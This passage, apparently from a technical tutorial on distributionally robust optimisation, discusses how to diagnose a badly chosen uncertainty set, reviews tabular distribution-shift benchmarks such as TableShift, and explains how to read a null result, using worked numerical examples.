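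### Signs of a wrong set

If the robust loss is near zero but the deployment loss is high, it is usually because the network has fit every training point and the set only reweights those points. Sagawa and colleagues saw this with group DRO and standard regularisation. Recomputing the robust loss around a held-out sample shows how much of the low loss was due to memorisation. If the held-out robust loss is also near zero, the set does not include the real shift.

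Weight can also concentrate on mislabelled points, since a good model has a high loss there. If 1% of the labels are wrong and only those points have a high loss, a chi-square ball of radius 0.333 allows their share of the weight to rise to 6.7%. Comparing the labels of the 100 most heavily weighted examples with those of 100 random ones can reveal this problem. If the heavily weighted examples have many more errors, robust training is mostly fitting the model to label errors.

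If the worst-case distribution concentrates at the edge of the input range, the robust loss may depend on where that range ends. Moving the limit and recomputing the loss will reveal any such dependence, as it did for the total variation ball. The dependence is acceptable if the limit is physical, but not if someone chose it arbitrarily.

Someone who knows the deployment setting should check created inputs. One way is to mix them with real records and ask that person to pick out the impossible ones, such as a newborn with a driving licence. A paediatrician should judge records of children, because a specialist in adult medicine might wrongly reject realistic ones.

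A robust loss above the deployment loss can be falsely reassuring, because the model may still fail on a whole group. Suppose that the robust error rate is 30%, a fifth of the new patients are children, and the model is wrong about every child and right about every adult. The deployment error rate is then only 20%. Comparing each group's loss under the worst case with its loss under the real shift reveals mismatches that the overall losses hide.

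### Benchmarks on tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, split accuracy drops on census and traffic data into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels. They compared 22 methods with 200 settings each, including robust methods and tree ensembles, which combine many small decision trees. The table gives the accuracy drop of a well-tuned tree ensemble, XGBoost, and the share due to the changed relation. The last column shows how well a straight line fits the relationship between accuracy before and after the shift, where 1 is a perfect fit.

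| Task and shift | Drop, points | Share from changed relation | Fit of line (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
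| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers constructed the last shift by sampling people by age, while the others occurred naturally. In 87% of the 169 pairs of places or years with a drop of more than 8 points, a changed relation accounted for over half of the drop. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features, such as local economic conditions, are the cause. When the relation changed, accuracy before the shift poorly predicted accuracy after it, so tuning on the training population can easily select the wrong settings.

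The ranking of methods changed from shift to shift, and the robust methods were sensitive to their settings. Namkoong's talk also analyzes 10,000 robust models with different distance types, radii and model types. The effect of the uncertainty set was inconsistent between predicting income and predicting insurance coverage, so the analysis gives no general reason to prefer one family of sets. Using trees instead of linear models or neural networks mattered much more than the choice of set.

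A larger version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised August 2025), had similar results. It tested 45 methods on 172 pairs from eight datasets, with 90,000 settings in all. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the way of choosing its settings had a bigger effect than the uncertainty set or its radius.

TableShift, the benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, such as whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They tried 19 methods with 100 tuning trials each. The robust learning methods among them were group DRO, chi-square DRO and CVaR DRO. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the share of the data with the highest losses. For the four-point model and a share of one half, that average is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5.

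No method consistently beat the tree ensembles. Robust methods tended to narrow the gap between accuracy before and after the shift, but they did this by lowering accuracy before it. A model that falls from 80% to 78% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 85% to 80%, but it is less accurate after the shift. The four-step test therefore compares deployment losses rather than gaps.

TableShift's design limits what it can show about uncertainty sets in three ways. All its DRO methods reweight the training data, so it did not test transport balls. Those methods all used a simple neural network, so comparing them with trees changes the model as well as the objective. Gardner and colleagues also chose settings by accuracy on the training population, which tends to favour a radius suited to data without shift.

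Across all tasks and models, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy before and after the shift, which seems to conflict with the weak fits in the table above. The correlation is probably high because they pooled 15 tasks of differing difficulty. Models are accurate on easy tasks both before and after a shift, even if their ranking within each task changes.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared several families of sets on the same shifts in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They divided US census data by state into 51 parts, then trained on each part and tested on the other 50, which gives 7,650 pairs over three prediction tasks. The robust methods used KL, chi-square, CVaR and Wasserstein sets, and a set that unifies transport and reweighting. Every method could use 32 labelled examples from the target state for tuning. Most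 users have less labelled target data than this, but accuracy estimates from 32 examples are still noisy, with a standard error of about 7 points when the true accuracy is 80%.

Zeng and colleagues' own method writes each census record as a sentence, uses a language model to turn it into a list of numbers (an embedding) and trains a small network on those numbers. Among pairs where one method led by more than one point, this network won 85% for income, 78% for change of address and 45% for insurance. This shows that better features can help more than a robust objective, but the robust methods used only the original table, so the experiment does not show whether a robust objective would help when used with the better features.

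### Experiments with a known shift

A simulation can show whether a set helps when its assumptions hold. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) simulates the choice of sites for a study whose results should apply to a different population. With no shift, the Wasserstein method had an average bias of 0.40 test-score points, compared with 0.37 for an existing method. Under the largest shift, its bias was 2.61 points, compared with 8.97 for the existing method. The Wasserstein method was given the correct value of the shift parameter, so its lead may be smaller in practice.

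Tests without any shift are just as important. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) reports a squared-error loss of 0.973 for Wasserstein training and 1.088 for ordinary training on unperturbed test data with a shift probability of 0. When the shift probability was 0.25, the improvement on unperturbed data fell from about 10% to 5%. A gain without a shift can't come from covering the shift, so it probably comes from the penalty on steep functions, and ordinary training with a well-tuned penalty might match it.

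Results on images also depend on the kind of shift. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes two kinds. In the first, some features occur only in training or only at deployment. In the second, shared features have a new relation to the label. Algorithms that did well on one kind showed limitations on the other. Similarly, the transport balls tested on CIFAR-10 helped on attacked images but not on new photographs.

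### What a null result shows

Suppose that robust training does no better at deployment than ordinary training. Before blaming the set, one should check that there was room for improvement. Liu and colleagues measure this by relative regret:

(error at deployment of the model trained before the shift) / (lowest error that the same type of model can reach at deployment) − 1

If the two errors are 20% and 19%, the regret is about 5% and no uncertainty set could reduce the error by more than one percentage point. Regret was small on five standard benchmarks where models are trained on the largest demographic group and tested on the smallest, so we would learn little about the sets from a null result there.

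If there was room for improvement, the remaining explanations are that optimisation or tuning failed, that the uncertainty set doesn't contain the shift, or that it contains the shift along with much worse ones.

Comparing the robust loss of both models over the same set and the same training data shows whether the optimisation worked. Robust training minimises this loss, so if the robustly trained model does not have the lower value, the optimisation failed. For neural networks, the search for the worst case should be thorough and equally long for both models, because a weak search makes a model look better than it is. Plotting the deployment loss at every radius shows whether the tuning worked. If some radius would have beaten ordinary training, but another was selected on the validation data, the tuning failed.

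One way to check whether the set lacks the shift is to split the labelled deployment data in two, add one half to the set as an extra distribution, and retrain. The new objective is the larger of the old robust loss and the loss on that half. If the set already contained the shift, the objective stays the same for every model. If retraining lowers the loss on the other half, the set contained neither the shift nor any other distribution on which the original model's loss was as high.

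In shift C, a tenth of the inputs are at x = 10. The four-point model has a loss of 3.25 under C, and a second model has a loss of 3.0 at every input. Over a chi-square ball of radius 0.05, the four-point model has a robust loss of 2.75, so robust training chooses it even though it does worse under C. Adding C to the set raises the four-point model's robust loss to 3.25, and training then correctly chooses the second model.

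Adding the shift to the set may also change nothing, because a much worse distribution in the set already determines the robust loss. In that case, it is better to shrink the set towards the change that really happened. Suppose that the second model instead has a loss of 3.5 everywhere, and that the set is a total variation ball of radius 0.1 with inputs up to 1000. The four-point model's robust loss is 102.4, so robust training chooses the second model whether or not C is added, although the four-point model is better under C. Lowering the input limit to 10 reduces the four-point model's robust loss to 3.4, so robust training chooses it instead.

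Namkoong's experiments suggest that overly broad sets are a problem in practice. Tree ensembles trained on the worst-case distribution of a KL set did better in the worst of 50 states, but their overall accuracy across states fell a lot. Namkoong also trained models on people under 25 and tested them on older people, using narrower sets that allowed changes only in the features that had shifted most. The results varied greatly with the choice of features, so a narrower set helps only if the user picks the right ones.

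If these experiments show that the set does not contain the shift, collecting new data may help more than changing the radius. Zeng and colleagues trained the embedding network further on 32 labelled examples from the target state. Its score on the insurance task rose by 5.4 points across the 500 pairs where the relation had changed most, and by 1.2 points across all pairs. New features can help too. A model trained in California without information on language did poorly in Puerto Rico, where language affects the outcome differently, and Namkoong reports that adding language features improved its performance there.
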